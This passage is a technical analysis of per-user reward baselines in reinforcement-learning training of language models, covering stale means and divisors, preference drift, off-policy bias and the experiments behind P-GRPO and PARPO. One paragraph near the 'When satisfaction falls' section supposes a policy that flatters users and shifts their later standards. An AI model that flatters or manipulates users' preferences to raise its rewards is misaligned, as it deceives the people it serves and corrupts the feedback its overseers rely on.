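| P-GRPO's pseudocode | 0 | −0.71 | +0.22 | +1.02 |
| start-up rule | +1.85 | +0.06 | +0.34 | +0.58 |
| A's true mean and standard deviation | +0.40 | −0.80 | 0 | +0.80 |

The rule does worst on the first rating, when its only information is the average user's score of 0.55. By the second, the baseline has risen to 0.75, but that is still below A's true mean, so the third rating gets an advantage of +0.34 although it is exactly average for A. The divisor also adjusts slowly and is still 0.12 at the fourth rating, more than twice A's true standard deviation. Using a cluster of users like A would have reduced the first advantage from +1.85 to +0.40. P-GRPO's pseudocode gives results closer to the true values for these four ratings, but by the fourth its divisor is based on just four scores and is only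 0.034.

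## When the stored statistics go out of date

A stored mean and standard deviation summarise a user's past rewards, so they go out of date when the rewards change. Most users' rewards can rise gradually as the policy improves. A single user's rewards can change if their preferences drift and they score the same response differently. Developers may also replace the reward model, which changes every user's rewards at once.

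Scoring old responses again helps to show whether a change in scores comes from the policy, the user or the reward model. If old responses still get their old scores and only new ones score higher, the policy has improved. If one user's scores for old responses have moved, that user has probably changed, and if everyone's have moved at once, the reward model is the likelier cause. When people give the scores, the trainer has to show them some responses twice, and may already do so to measure how repeatable the scores are.

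A new reward model is the easiest case to handle, because developers know when they introduce it. They can use it to rescore each user's recent responses and recompute the statistics before training continues. Preference drift is harder to handle because developers don't know when it happens. Wang and colleagues list P-GRPO's assumption of unchanging preference groups as a limitation, and they warn in their ethics statement that drift could disadvantage users whose needs change. Zhang and colleagues also describe preferences as non-stationary, but use this to argue for a better reward model. Neither team tests its stored statistics on users whose preferences change.

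### How long old rewards linger

Suppose a user's mean reward jumps to a new level. After $k$ new rewards, the share of the original error that remains in the stored mean is

$$\frac{n}{n+k}\ \text{ for a plain mean over } n \text{ old rewards},\qquad \rho^k\ \text{ for a moving average.}$$

With 1,000 old rewards and 100 new ones, a plain mean keeps 91% of the error. Halving the error takes 1,000 new rewards, and reducing it to 10% takes 9,000. An exponential moving average with $\rho=0.9$ keeps 35% of the error after ten updates and less than 10% after 22, however long the history is.

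P-GRPO uses a plain mean over a cluster's whole training history. PARPO uses a moving average, but updates it only once for each batch that contains the user. A user who appears in one batch in twenty needs about 440 batches to get those 22 updates, and the policy keeps changing in the meantime.

Under gradual change, a plain mean falls further and further behind. If the user's mean moves by $\delta$ per reward, the lag is about $\delta n/2$ after $n$ rewards. A moving average settles at a constant lag of $\delta/(1-\rho)$. A shorter memory therefore follows the user more closely, but it is also noisier. If the trainer updates the average after every rating and the ratings are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of the stored mean is

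$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}+\frac{\delta^2}{(1-\rho)^2}.$$

Suppose the policy learns to please user B, and B's mean reward rises steadily from 0.30 to 0.50 over 1,000 ratings while the standard deviation stays at 0.20. The table compares several memory lengths at the end of that rise.

| Stored mean | Lag | Noise (standard deviation) | Increase in mean squared advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
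| plain mean | 0.100 | 0.006 | 25% |
| $\rho=0.98$ | 0.010 | 0.020 | 1.3% |
| $\rho=0.9$ | 0.002 | 0.046 | 5% |
| $\rho=0.5$ | 0.0004 | 0.115 | 33% |

The best value here is about 0.984, but anything between 0.9 and 0.99 costs little.

For the mean, the shorter end of that range works better when ratings change suddenly. Suppose user A's mean falls by ten standard deviations, from 0.80 to 0.30, and the divisor stays at 0.05. Summed over all later ratings, the squared advantages are too large by $100/(1-\rho^2)$, which is 526 for $\rho=0.9$ and 2,525 for $\rho=0.98$. While the mean is stable, the shorter memory adds about 0.04 more per rating than the longer one. The shorter memory therefore gives a smaller total excess if a fall this large happens more than once in about 47,000 ratings, or if a fall of one standard deviation happens more than once in about 470.

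A plain mean isn't always a problem, though. Suppose a P-GRPO cluster has pass-or-fail rewards and its pass rate rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.7 during training. At the end, the stored mean is 0.55 and the stored standard deviation is 0.50. These give +0.90 for a pass and −1.11 for a failure, whereas up-to-date statistics would give +0.65 and −1.53. The noise relative to the gradient is only about 11% higher. In a short training run with stable users, a trainer could easily miss the lag.

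Forgetting also doesn't help when one user changes but the rest of their cluster doesn't. If one member of a cluster of users like A begins to score like B, the other members' rewards keep the cluster mean near 0.80, so an ordinary response for that user gets an advantage of −10. The trainer has to move this user to another cluster or keep an individual mean for them as well.

### Noise, and its effect on learning

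On fresh responses, a stale mean adds noise to the gradient but no bias, because the proof that baselines add no bias holds for any value that does not depend on the response. The noise can be large. After A's fall, each of A's advantages is lower by $0.50/0.05=10$, and their mean square rises from 1 to 101. If a batch contains one rating from A and 127 from users with accurate statistics, A's rating accounts for about 44% of the batch's total squared advantage.

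In the example with two equally likely responses, A now scores the better response 0.35 and the worse one 0.25, so their advantages are −9 and −11. Sampling the better response changes A's weight by −4.5, in the wrong direction, and sampling the worse one changes it by +5.5. The average is still the correct +0.5, but the standard deviation of single updates is 5. It takes 100 ratings from A to bring the standard error down to 0.5, the size of the gradient, whereas one rating would have been enough with an accurate mean.

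These updates also change which responses the policy samples for the next step. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) show that this effect matters even when two baselines give equally noisy gradients. They trained policies to choose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The gradient's variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so baselines half a unit above and below the value that minimises it give the same variance. All fifteen runs with the higher baseline ended at the best action, but with the lower one, policies settled quickly on a single action, which in some runs was the second-best.

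When the baseline is low, most sampled actions have a positive advantage, so the policy repeats whatever it happened to try. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. When the baseline is high, most sampled actions have a negative advantage, so the policy moves away from what it just did and explores for longer. In a simpler problem with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs got stuck on the worse action, and this happened more often at larger step sizes.

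A stored mean is too low if the policy has since improved, which should make training more committal, and too high if the user has since become less satisfied. Chung and colleagues' results mainly concern the natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the chosen action and so makes updates for rare actions very large. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) finds that the variance of this method is unbounded with or without a baseline, and that using the expected reward as the baseline helps by making updates less aggressive. Language models are generally trained with the ordinary gradient, for which Chung and colleagues saw similar behaviour in experiments but also proved a more favourable convergence result. The effect probably has the same direction in language models, but its size is unknown.

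A high baseline looks riskier in a language model than in these small problems. When the policy has three actions, probability that leaves one of them must go to the other two. A language model has an astronomical number of possible responses, most of them nonsense, so pushing down the probability of every response it samples for user A can move some probability to text that nobody would want. These pushes cancel on average over fresh samples, but training uses only a few of A's samples at a time.

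### Clipped updates and older responses

The cancellation fails under clipping. Suppose the trainer takes several gradient steps on one batch with a clipping limit of 20%. With an accurate mean, the probability of A's better response can rise by 20% and that of the worse one can fall by 20%. With the stale mean, both responses have large negative advantages, so both probabilities can fall to the limit. The update then reflects little of A's preference between them. This is less of a concern in P-GRPO's experiments, where clipping almost never occurred.

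It also fails when the responses come from an older version of the policy, which is common with human feedback because people take time to respond. If the older policy is $\mu$ and the trainer makes no correction for the difference, a baseline $b$ contributes

$$-b\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

to the expected update. This is zero when $\pi_\theta=\mu$ but generally not otherwise. A higher baseline pushes the policy away from the older policy's responses, good and bad alike. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which lowering the baseline amounts to adding a term that makes the policy imitate the older one. Weighting each response by $\pi_\theta/\mu$ restores the cancellation, but the weights can be very noisy, and clipping them brings some of the bias back.

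Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, work out which policy such training ends at if it continues on the same old responses. They treat the policy as a table with one adjustable number per response. If the baseline is below the older policy's mean reward, the final policy is at least as good as the older one and usually keeps several responses. If the baseline equals that mean, the policy typically collapses to one response. If the baseline is above the mean, the final policy can be worse than the older one and depends on where training started.

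Take three responses that A now scores 0.36, 0.30 and 0.24, and suppose the older policy produced each a third of the time. Its mean reward is 0.30. Applying Arnal and colleagues' formulas gives these final policies:

| Baseline | Best response | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 53% | 33% | 13% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80, with the current policy starting at 30%, 30% and 40% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

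With the stale baseline of 0.80, the policy ends up giving only the worst response, because that response started with a slightly higher probability. The expected update to a response's pre-softmax score in the table is $\mu(y)(r(y)-b)+\pi(y)(b-\bar r_\mu)$, where $\mu(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the response's probabilities under the older and current policies, and $\bar r_\mu$ is the older policy's mean reward. If $b$ is 0.50 above that mean, the second term raises every response's score by half its current probability. If the worst response is ten percentage points more probable than the best, this term adds 0.05 in its favour, while the difference in rewards adds only 0.04 in favour of the best.

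The exact mean looks ideal in the middle row only because the older policy sampled all three responses equally often. If it had given the best response 2% of the time and each of the others 49%, training with a baseline equal to its mean reward would leave only the middle response. A baseline of 0.20 would keep the best response at about 4%, and later rounds could increase it further. Arnal and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline somewhat below the mean, though a very low one slows learning. They report that experiments with bandits and with Llama 8B and Qwen 3B models on reasoning tasks support this. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux et al., 2025) also calls the baseline critical to performance on older data.

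The direction of the lag therefore matters. When the policy improves, the stored mean tends to be too low, which is the safer error when training on older responses. When a user becomes less satisfied, it is too high. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the total weights on passes and failures for pass-or-fail rewards. If the baseline is too high by $\delta$ and the pass rate is $p$, passes have a total weight of $p(1-p-\delta)$ and failures $(1-p)(p+\delta)$. The two are equal when the baseline is accurate. If a user's pass rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the stored mean does not move, the weights are 0.05 and 0.45, so training puts nine times as much weight on suppressing failures as on reinforcing passes. On older responses, this may mostly suppress failures that the current policy would no longer produce.

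*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) adds that when training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, the baseline for older data must equal a particular value at the best policy, and the group mean attains that value. A suitable constant shift can still help, because it makes training more cautious when the old responses cover only some of the possibilities. The trainer chooses that shift and applies it to every user, whereas a stale mean introduces an unintended shift that differs from user to user.

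### PARPO after a real fall

PARPO uses the group mean as its baseline unless the mean is below a lower limit set by the user's history. An outdated limit has no effect if the user's rewards have risen, because the new group means are far above it, but it becomes the baseline if the rewards have fallen.

With $\gamma=1$, A's limit is $0.80-0.05=0.75$. After the fall, a group with rewards of 0.35 and 0.25 has a mean of 0.30, but the baseline is 0.75, so the personalised advantages are −8 and −10. Using the group mean as the baseline would have given +1 and −1. PARPO also adds an advantage for general quality, but with equal weights, the response with a reward of 0.35 would still get a total of about −7 if its general quality were one standard deviation above the group's mean.

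If $\rho=0.9$ and the trainer reads the limit before each update, both responses keep negative personalised advantages for 16 batches that contain A, and the limit stays above the group mean for 22 such batches. A's variance does not protect against this, because PARPO computes it within each batch, where the rewards are as close together as before. Zhang and colleagues' error bound does account for it, and is at least 10 for A just after the fall.

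The limit was meant to stabilise training, and it may do so when one unlucky group scores badly. But it applies in the same way when a group scores badly because the user's standards have changed. A trainer could suspend the limit for a user after, say, three consecutive groups below it. If 13% of B's groups fall below the limit by chance, as estimated earlier, three consecutive groups would all do so about once in 450 times.

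### A stale divisor

An error in the stored standard deviation changes a user's influence even on fresh responses, and changing the reward model can make that error large. If the new model's rewards for user A vary ten times as widely and the trainer still divides by the old standard deviation, A's influence rises tenfold.

In P-GRPO, a jump in the mean also inflates the divisor. Suppose a cluster of users like A has 1,000 stored rewards when a new reward model lowers its mean from 0.80 to 0.30. The running variance treats the gap between the old and the new level as ordinary spread:

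| New rewards | Stored mean | Stored standard deviation | Advantage of a reward of 0.30 | Influence relative to correct statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.05 | −10 | 100% |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −3.0 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.25 | −1.0 | 20% |

The larger divisor dampens the noise and the cluster's preferences equally, but it dampens the preferences for far longer. After 31,000 new rewards, the stored standard deviation is still more than twice the true value.

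A short memory is less attractive for the variance than for the mean. With $\rho=0.9$, a moving average is about as precise as a plain average of 19 ratings, so the estimated standard deviation would typically be off by around 17%. But combining a fast mean with a slow variance still inflates the divisor, because the first few ratings after a jump are far from the stored mean. With $\rho=0.9$ for A's mean and 0.98 for the variance, the divisor would reach about three times its true value.

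A better estimate for this purpose uses differences between consecutive ratings. If two ratings are independent and have the same mean, half their squared difference has an expected value of $\sigma^2$. A jump then affects only the pair on either side of it. With $\rho=0.98$, A's divisor would rise only to about 0.07. The method needs about one and a half times as many ratings for the same precision, and it underestimates the spread if users tend to ask similar questions in a row.

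A trainer may also have reason to let the divisor lag on purpose, because an up-to-date one gives user B more influence once the policy has learnt to please B. If the trainer sees the standard deviation as B's unit of measurement, they could estimate it once, on responses from the starting policy, and change it only when the reward model changes or B visibly starts to use the scale differently.

### Ways of forgetting, and alternatives to it

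A moving average is the simplest way to keep a mean up to date, since it needs only one stored number and one constant. The trainer could instead average the last $W$ ratings, which removes the influence of older ratings after $W$ new ones but requires storing all $W$. A window of 19 is as noisy as a moving average with $\rho=0.9$. Ten ratings after a jump, 47% of the resulting error remains in the window's mean, compared with 35% for the moving average. After 19 ratings, the window's mean has no remaining error, while the moving average still has 14%. This difference is hardly worth the extra storage, unless the trainer wants to keep the raw ratings anyway.

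Change detection uses a long rating history until new ratings contradict it. The trainer compares the average of the last $k$ ratings with the stored mean and raises an alarm if they differ by more than, say, three standard errors. One or two ratings are enough to detect A's fall. For a drop of half a standard deviation, the expected difference reaches three standard errors only after 36 ratings. After an alarm, the trainer can count the whole old history as five ratings instead of deleting it, and 20 new ratings then reduce the error to 20% of its initial size.

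A test that flags a user when their recent average reward differs from the stored average by more than three standard errors will raise some false alarms. If 10,000 users are stable and their averages are roughly normal, testing each of them once produces about 27. A user who spends a week on unusually hard questions can also trigger one, although neither the user nor the policy has changed. Comparing rewards only on prompts of similar difficulty would help, but few users ask enough questions for that.

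SPO, which stores a success rate for each prompt, ties forgetting to changes in the policy. Xu and Ding measure how far the policy has moved since it last answered the prompt by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero for identical policies and grows as their probabilities diverge. Before adding a new reward, they multiply the weight of the old evidence by

$$\rho=2^{-D/D_{\text{half}}},$$

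with fixed limits on how small and how large $\rho$ may be. $D_{\text{half}}$ is the amount of change at which the old evidence loses half its weight. If the evidence is worth $N$ rewards, the new reward gets a weight of $1/(\rho N+1)$. With $N=20$, this is 5% if the policy has not changed and $\rho$ is 1, and 9% if $D=D_{\text{half}}$.

This rule works well for a user who returns after a long absence, since the policy may have changed a lot while the number of that user's ratings has not. In Xu and Ding's mathematics training, the stored baseline cut the variance of the raw rewards by nearly 50%, so it remained useful while the policy improved. The ablations they list remove the baseline or its initial estimate, and don't test the forgetting rule separately. But if A's preferences change while the policy stays the same, $D$ is zero and the old evidence fades as slowly as the limits allow,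 so the rule would need to be combined with change detection.

SPO also subtracts the batch average from all advantages, which deals with changes that affect every user equally. If a new reward model adds 0.20 to every reward, all stored means are too low by 0.20, and subtracting the average advantage removes the error immediately. The subtraction has to happen before the trainer divides by each user's standard deviation, because the same 0.20 is four standard deviations for user A and one for user B. It doesn't help when only one user's rewards drift.

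The leave-one-out mean of a group scored by one user can't go out of date, because it contains only current rewards. But older responses can still cause problems. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that although the advantages in a group sum to zero, the loss multiplies each one by the response's log-probability under the current policy. When the responses come from different older versions of the policy, the high-scoring and low-scoring ones can have quite different log-probabilities, so their contributions to the loss no longer balance.

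Action-centred bandit algorithms tolerate a shifting baseline by never estimating it. To compare two options, they multiply each reward by

$$\frac{a-p}{p(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the probability of choosing the first option and $a$ is 1 if the algorithm chose it and 0 otherwise. This factor averages to zero, so anything in the reward that doesn't depend on the choice drops out on average, even if it changes with every rating. The average of the products is then the difference between the two options.

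The gradient of the log-probability also averages to zero, so the policy gradient already has this protection on fresh responses. In both cases the unmodelled baseline still adds noise. If the baseline is off by 0.50, an action-centred estimate of a 0.10 gap needs about 100 ratings to bring its standard error down to 0.10 when $p=0.5$, and about 280 when $p=0.9$. Action-centring guarantees that drift won't bias the comparison, but it doesn't replace a good running mean.

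### When satisfaction falls

A baseline that follows a user closely makes a lasting fall in reward hard to see in the advantages. Suppose A becomes less and less satisfied, and the mean reward falls from 0.80 to 0.30 in 250 steps of 0.002. A moving average with $\rho=0.9$ stays 0.02 behind, so A's average advantage is −0.4 during the fall and returns to zero afterwards. The advantages show only a slight dip and a recovery, although A's mean reward is still 0.30. The trainer therefore has to log raw rewards for each user. An average over users isn't enough, because if 5% of users fall by 0.50 and the rest rise by 0.03, the overall mean goes up slightly.

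Even raw rewards can mislead if the policy changes what users want. A policy that flatters someone may get steady scores of 0.80 while that person comes to find plain answers disappointing. The stored mean is then up to date, and the trainer can detect the change only by having the user score old, plain responses again. Training as described so far credits each reward to the response that received it, so it doesn't directly reward the policy for shifting a user's later standards, but it could if the reward covered a long series of conversations. The trainer can find out that a user's preference has changed, but can't decide from statistics alone whether the policy should serve the old preference or the new one.

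The table lists signs worth monitoring for each user. The limits for the average advantage assume 50 ratings on different prompts.

| Sign | With accurate statistics | Likely meaning of a departure |
|---|---|---|
| average advantage | between about −0.4 and +0.4 | the stored mean is stale |
| mean squared advantage | about 1 | well above 1: stale mean or divisor too small; well below 1: divisor too large |
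| raw mean reward | steady or rising | a fall means worse responses, a stricter user or a new reward model |
| scores for a fixed set of old responses | steady | the user or the reward model has changed |
| share of groups in which PARPO's lower limit applies | low and steady | a sudden rise suggests a real fall in rewards |
| change in the policy since it produced the response | small | errors in the baseline now bias the gradient |

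The row for mean squared advantage applies when the baseline is the user's mean. If the baseline is a group mean, the mean squared advantage should be lower, so the trainer should watch for changes from its usual level instead.

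## What the experiments show

In the experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, rewards come from correct answers, from overlap with a reference text, or from a language model that applies the same rubric to every user. Neither group trained a model on scores that people gave to its responses, so the experiments don't include differences in how severely people score. At most, they test whether the method helps when some users are harder to satisfy than others.

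### P-GRPO's four datasets

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, open models with roughly 2, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Task | Preference clusters | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | pick the film a user watched next from four options | ten, by age, gender and occupation | correct answer, plus a tenth as much for valid formatting |
| Goodreads | write a book review with a given star rating | five, one per star rating | word overlap with a real review |
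| KGRec | describe the next song a user will listen to | ten, by listening history | word overlap with the song's description |
| synthetic reviews | write a song review | seven invented personas | word overlap with a review by Qwen3-32B |

MovieLens contains about a million ratings by 6,040 people, the kind of data per-user means were invented for, but the experiment doesn't use these ratings as rewards. Each choice is among four films, and the three wrong ones are random films the user hasn't watched, so a model could probably do quite well by choosing the best-known film without knowing anything about the user.

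The Goodreads clusters group reviews by rating, not by user, so someone who gives one book five stars and another two appears in two clusters. The prompt also already states the rating that the review should have. The personas in the synthetic dataset do have distinct tastes and styles. For example, a 65-year-old urban planner likes jazz and dislikes electronic dance music, and a 13-year-old likes pop and dislikes metal. For each persona, Qwen3-32B wrote 200 positive reviews of songs in the favourite genre and 200 less favourable reviews of other songs. The policy is therefore rewarded for imitating a larger model's portrayal of these people.

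### Film prediction

The most detailed results are for Qwen3-8B on MovieLens. GRPO picked the right film 71.9% of the time and P-GRPO 75.7%. A version that normalises by each cluster's rewards in the current batch, without a running history, reached 73.7%. Variational Preference Learning, Poddar and colleagues' method that infers a vector for each user, reached 75.3%.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of clusters and replaced some cluster labels with random ones. The table includes the accuracy gap between the best and worst clusters, which they use as a measure of fairness.

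| Version | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.7190 | 0.125 |
| P-GRPO, 1 cluster | 0.7299 | 0.101 |
| P-GRPO, 5 clusters | 0.7522 | 0.085 |
| P-GRPO, 10 clusters | 0.7566 | 0.113 |
| P-GRPO, 15 clusters | 0.7520 | 0.102 |
| P-GRPO, 20 clusters | 0.7566 | 0.069 |
| P-GRPO, 25 clusters | 0.7612 | 0.094 |
| P-GRPO, 30 clusters | 0.7467 | 0.169 |
| P-GRPO, 50 clusters | 0.7409 | 0.269 |
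| 10 clusters, 25% random labels | 0.7516 | 0.117 |
| 10 clusters, 50% random labels | 0.7428 | 0.120 |
| 10 clusters, 75% random labels | 0.7393 | 0.187 |
| 10 clusters, all labels random | 0.7203 | 0.184 |

The significance test compares the models' answers across test questions. It can show that one trained model is better than another, but not that training both again would give the same ranking. Showing that would require training each version several times with different random seeds, but the tables give only one result per version.

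Two rows of the table give a rough estimate of the noise. When all labels are random, every cluster mean soon approaches the overall mean, so the algorithm is almost the same as the version with one cluster. Wang and colleagues describe both versions as a global baseline, yet their accuracies differ by 0.0096. The accuracies of the five versions with 5 to 25 clusters vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.004.

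By this standard, P-GRPO's gain of 0.038 over GRPO is probably not just luck, but its lead of 0.0035 over Variational Preference Learning could easily be. The gain over GRPO is 0.011 with one cluster and only 0.001 with random labels, so most of it seems to depend on having the right clusters. The steady decline as labels become more random supports this, because five runs would fall in exactly that order only once in 120 times if the labels made no difference.

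The fairness results are much weaker. The gap is 0.113 for P-GRPO with ten clusters and 0.125 for GRPO, but P-GRPO with one cluster does better than both, at 0.101. The two nearly identical global versions differ by 0.083, about seven times the 0.012 improvement of ten clusters over GRPO. As labels become random, the gap rises to 0.184, well above GRPO's level, although Wang and colleagues write that it returns towards that level.

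It is also unclear which groups of users the gap compares when the number of clusters changes. A model trained with one cluster has no best and worst cluster, so its gap must come from some other division of the users. If the other rows use their own training clusters, part of the increase at fifty clusters is due to chance. With one test question per user, clusters of equal size and a true accuracy of 75% in every cluster, the expected gap would be about 0.05 for ten clusters and 0.18 for fifty. If all rows use the same division, the gap of 0.269 is more worrying, because it would mean that training with fifty clusters made the model much less accurate for some users than for others.

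### A gain larger than the correction

The MovieLens result is hard to interpret because the clusters barely differ in their rewards. Under GRPO, the best and worst clusters differ in accuracy by 0.125. Even if half the users were in the best cluster and half in the worst, the variance between clusters would be only $0.125^2/4=0.0039$. The variance of a pass-or-fail reward with a 71.9% pass rate is 0.202. Replacing the overall mean with the cluster mean would remove less than 2% of the variance, compared with about 75% for users A and B.

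The divisors are similar too. Clusters with pass rates of 0.66 and 0.78 have standard deviations of 0.47 and 0.41, so dividing by them changes the clusters' relative influence by about 14%. Yet accuracy rises from 0.730 with one cluster to 0.757 with ten, a larger gain than one would expect from such small corrections.

The MovieLens prompt gives the user's age, gender and occupation in words but leaves out the cluster, so the labels don't enter training through the prompt. Pass rates may have differed more early in training, but the difference would have had to be several times as large to matter. Or the noise between runs may be larger than the few available runs suggest. Training the one-cluster and ten-cluster versions five times each would test this and take little compute.

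Shared settings also complicate the comparison with GRPO. Wang and colleagues searched over learning rates, penalties and group sizes, then used the same settings for both methods. P-GRPO's offset lengthens the expected step by a factor of $G/(G-1)$, and its advantages have a different typical size, so a learning rate that suits one method may be too low for the other. Optimisers such as Adam compensate for a constant difference in scale, so this may explain little of the difference in results, but it makes the faster convergence in P-GRPO's training curves less informative than the final accuracy.

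Wang and colleagues report another comparison for Qwen3-8B with four options, where P-GRPO reached 65.77% and GRPO 63.79%. P-GRPO's accuracy is about ten percentage points lower than in the table above and GRPO's about eight, and the gain is only half as large. Their descriptions of the task and the model don't explain the difference. P-GRPO was more accurate in both comparisons, and remained so when they increased the number of options at test time to as many as eleven. Still, whatever changed in the set-up affected accuracy more than the choice of algorithm did.

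### Reviews and song descriptions

On the writing tasks, the gains range from none to moderate. Wang and colleagues measure overlap with the reference text using three ROUGE scores. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order.

| Dataset and model | ROUGE-1, GRPO | ROUGE-1, P-GRPO |
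|---|---|---|
| synthetic reviews, Qwen3-8B | 0.6075 | 0.6267 |
| synthetic reviews, Gemma-2B | 0.6042 | 0.6133 |
| Goodreads, Qwen3-8B | 0.6076 | 0.6138 |
| Goodreads, Gemma-2B | 0.5526 | 0.5534 |
| KGRec, Qwen3-8B | 0.4340 | 0.4649 |
| KGRec, Gemma-2B | 0.5603 | 0.5618 |

The Goodreads test set has 5,000 reviews, and the reported standard deviations across reviews are about 0.1. Assuming the two models' scores are independent, the gain for Qwen3-8B is about three standard errors, and the gain for Gemma-2B is less than half a standard error. Gemma-2B's ROUGE-L score falls by 0.005, about two standard errors. These calculations again leave out the variation between training runs.

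P-GRPO's largest relative gain may be a copying error. One table lists its ROUGE-2 score for Qwen3-8B on KGRec as 0.1067, 35% above GRPO's 0.0790, but a more detailed table lists 0.0856, 8% above GRPO. The figure 0.1067 also appears as Gemma-2B's score on the same dataset.

Wang and colleagues then had language models compare the responses. They gave each judge the prompt, the reference answer, any user profile, and one response from each method, without saying which method produced which. Across two judge models and three versions of the instructions, P-GRPO won 50.1% to 56.0% of comparisons on KGRec and 67.3% to 75.0% on Goodreads. On KGRec, changing the instructions moved one judge's win rate from 50.1% to 54.6%, so the wording mattered about as much as the training method. The two judges agreed moderately on individual pairs, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect)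 of 0.52 on KGRec and 0.46 on Goodreads.

The Goodreads win rates are the strongest result on any of the writing tasks, and it isn't clear what produced them. With both models, P-GRPO improved word overlap more on KGRec than on Goodreads, but the judges favoured it more on Goodreads. A better fit to individual users can't explain their preference, because the Goodreads dataset has no user profiles. The reviews may have matched their star ratings better, or had a style that language models rate highly. Comparing the reviews' length and sentiment would help to distinguish these explanations.

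A further experiment varied how distinct the synthetic personas were. ROUGE-1 fell from 0.514 for the most distinct set to 0.478 for the least distinct. Wang and colleagues take the decline to mean that P-GRPO safely turns into GRPO when clusters overlap, but they give no GRPO scores for these personas. The reference reviews also changed from one set to the next, so some sets may have been harder to imitate.

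P-GRPO did little harm to the models' general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Qwen3-8B stayed within 0.06 percentage points of its original score after training on any of the four datasets, and Gemma-2B lost at most 0.6 points.

### Groups that the policy can choose

Wang and colleagues call the version that normalises within each cluster's current batch Stratified GRPO. An earlier method has the same name and a similar formula, and its results are considerably stronger. In *Stratified GRPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions using a search engine. They grouped responses to the same prompt into strata, such as those with no search, one search, or two. They compared each response only with others in its stratum, by subtracting the stratum's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. This improved the average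 score across a set of question-answering benchmarks by up to 11.3 points over GRPO.

It would be tempting to count this as evidence for normalising by user. But the policy decides how often to search, and it can't decide who is asking. Let $p_k$ be the probability of stratum $k$ and $\mu_k$ its mean reward. The gradient of the expected reward has two parts:

$$\nabla J=\sum_k p_k\nabla\mu_k+\sum_k\mu_k\nabla p_k.$$

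The left-hand sum improves the responses within each stratum, and the other moves the policy towards strata with higher rewards. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected update under their method is

$$\sum_k\frac{p_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}\nabla\mu_k,$$

which contains nothing from the other sum. Suppose the policy answers 60% of questions correctly with a search and 20% without. Stratified advantages average zero in both strata, so on average they give the policy no reason to search more. In practice, Zhu and colleagues mix these advantages with ordinary GRPO advantages, which puts some of that incentive back.

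Leaving out part of the gradient can still help early in training. A policy that hasn't yet learnt to use several searches may do worse with them, and GRPO then discourages them before the policy can improve. Zhu and colleagues found that GRPO failed to explore policies with more than one search call. If the strata are users, $\nabla p_k$ is zero, so subtracting their means discards none of the gradient. But the policy doesn't choose between users, so there is also no risk of it settling on one stratum too early. The 11.3 points are therefore weak evidence of what P-GRPO or PARPO should gain.

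Comparing P-GRPO with per-cluster batch statistics mainly tests the value of a longer history. With groups of eight, for example, a batch of 128 responses contains 16 prompts, so ten clusters would have fewer than two prompts each on average. If a cluster has only one prompt in the batch, its statistics equal the group's, and the method is the same as GRPO for that prompt. An accuracy between GRPO's and P-GRPO's is therefore about what one would expect.

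### PARPO without its user statistics

Zhang and colleagues come closer to testing statistics for individual users, although their users are invented too. On ETAPP, an assistant helps 16 personas with tasks such as scheduling, shopping and email. The language-model judge marks personalisation, proactive help and procedure (correct tool use and task completion) from 0 to 5 each. The judge score is the total divided by 15.

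Besides PARPO, the full system has a memory of useful skills, linked in a graph to users and tools, and a learned preference model that is meant to separate a user's own interests from a tendency to follow the crowd. On ETAPP, the full system scored 0.771 with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 0.741 for SkillRL, the strongest competitor, and 0.673 for GRPO. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.833, 0.779 and 0.746.

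These comparisons can't show what the user statistics contribute. The ablation is more useful because Zhang and colleagues remove one part of the system at a time. The full system's scores match those of the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Personalisation | Proactive help | Procedure | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full system | 4.23 | 3.48 | 3.84 | 0.7708 |
| without user statistics | 3.90 | 3.37 | 3.60 | 0.7247 |
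| GRPO in place of PARPO | 3.93 | 3.36 | 3.55 | 0.7225 |
| without general-quality reward | 3.77 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 0.7198 |
| without personalised reward | 3.75 | 3.33 | 3.73 | 0.7208 |
| without learned preference model | 4.00 | 3.53 | 3.88 | 0.7604 |
| without that model's interest part | 3.85 | 3.30 | 3.64 | 0.7188 |
| without that model's conformity part | 3.72 | 3.41 | 3.69 | 0.7214 |
| without skill memory | 3.66 | 3.19 | 3.66 | 0.7006 |

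The version of PARPO without user statistics still normalises general quality and personal preference separately, but uses only group statistics for both. It scores 0.002 more than GRPO, so on these figures the user statistics account for nearly all of PARPO's gain of 0.048. This is the most direct evidence in either paper that statistics for individual users help. All three marks improve, so the gain in personalisation does not come at the expense of procedure.

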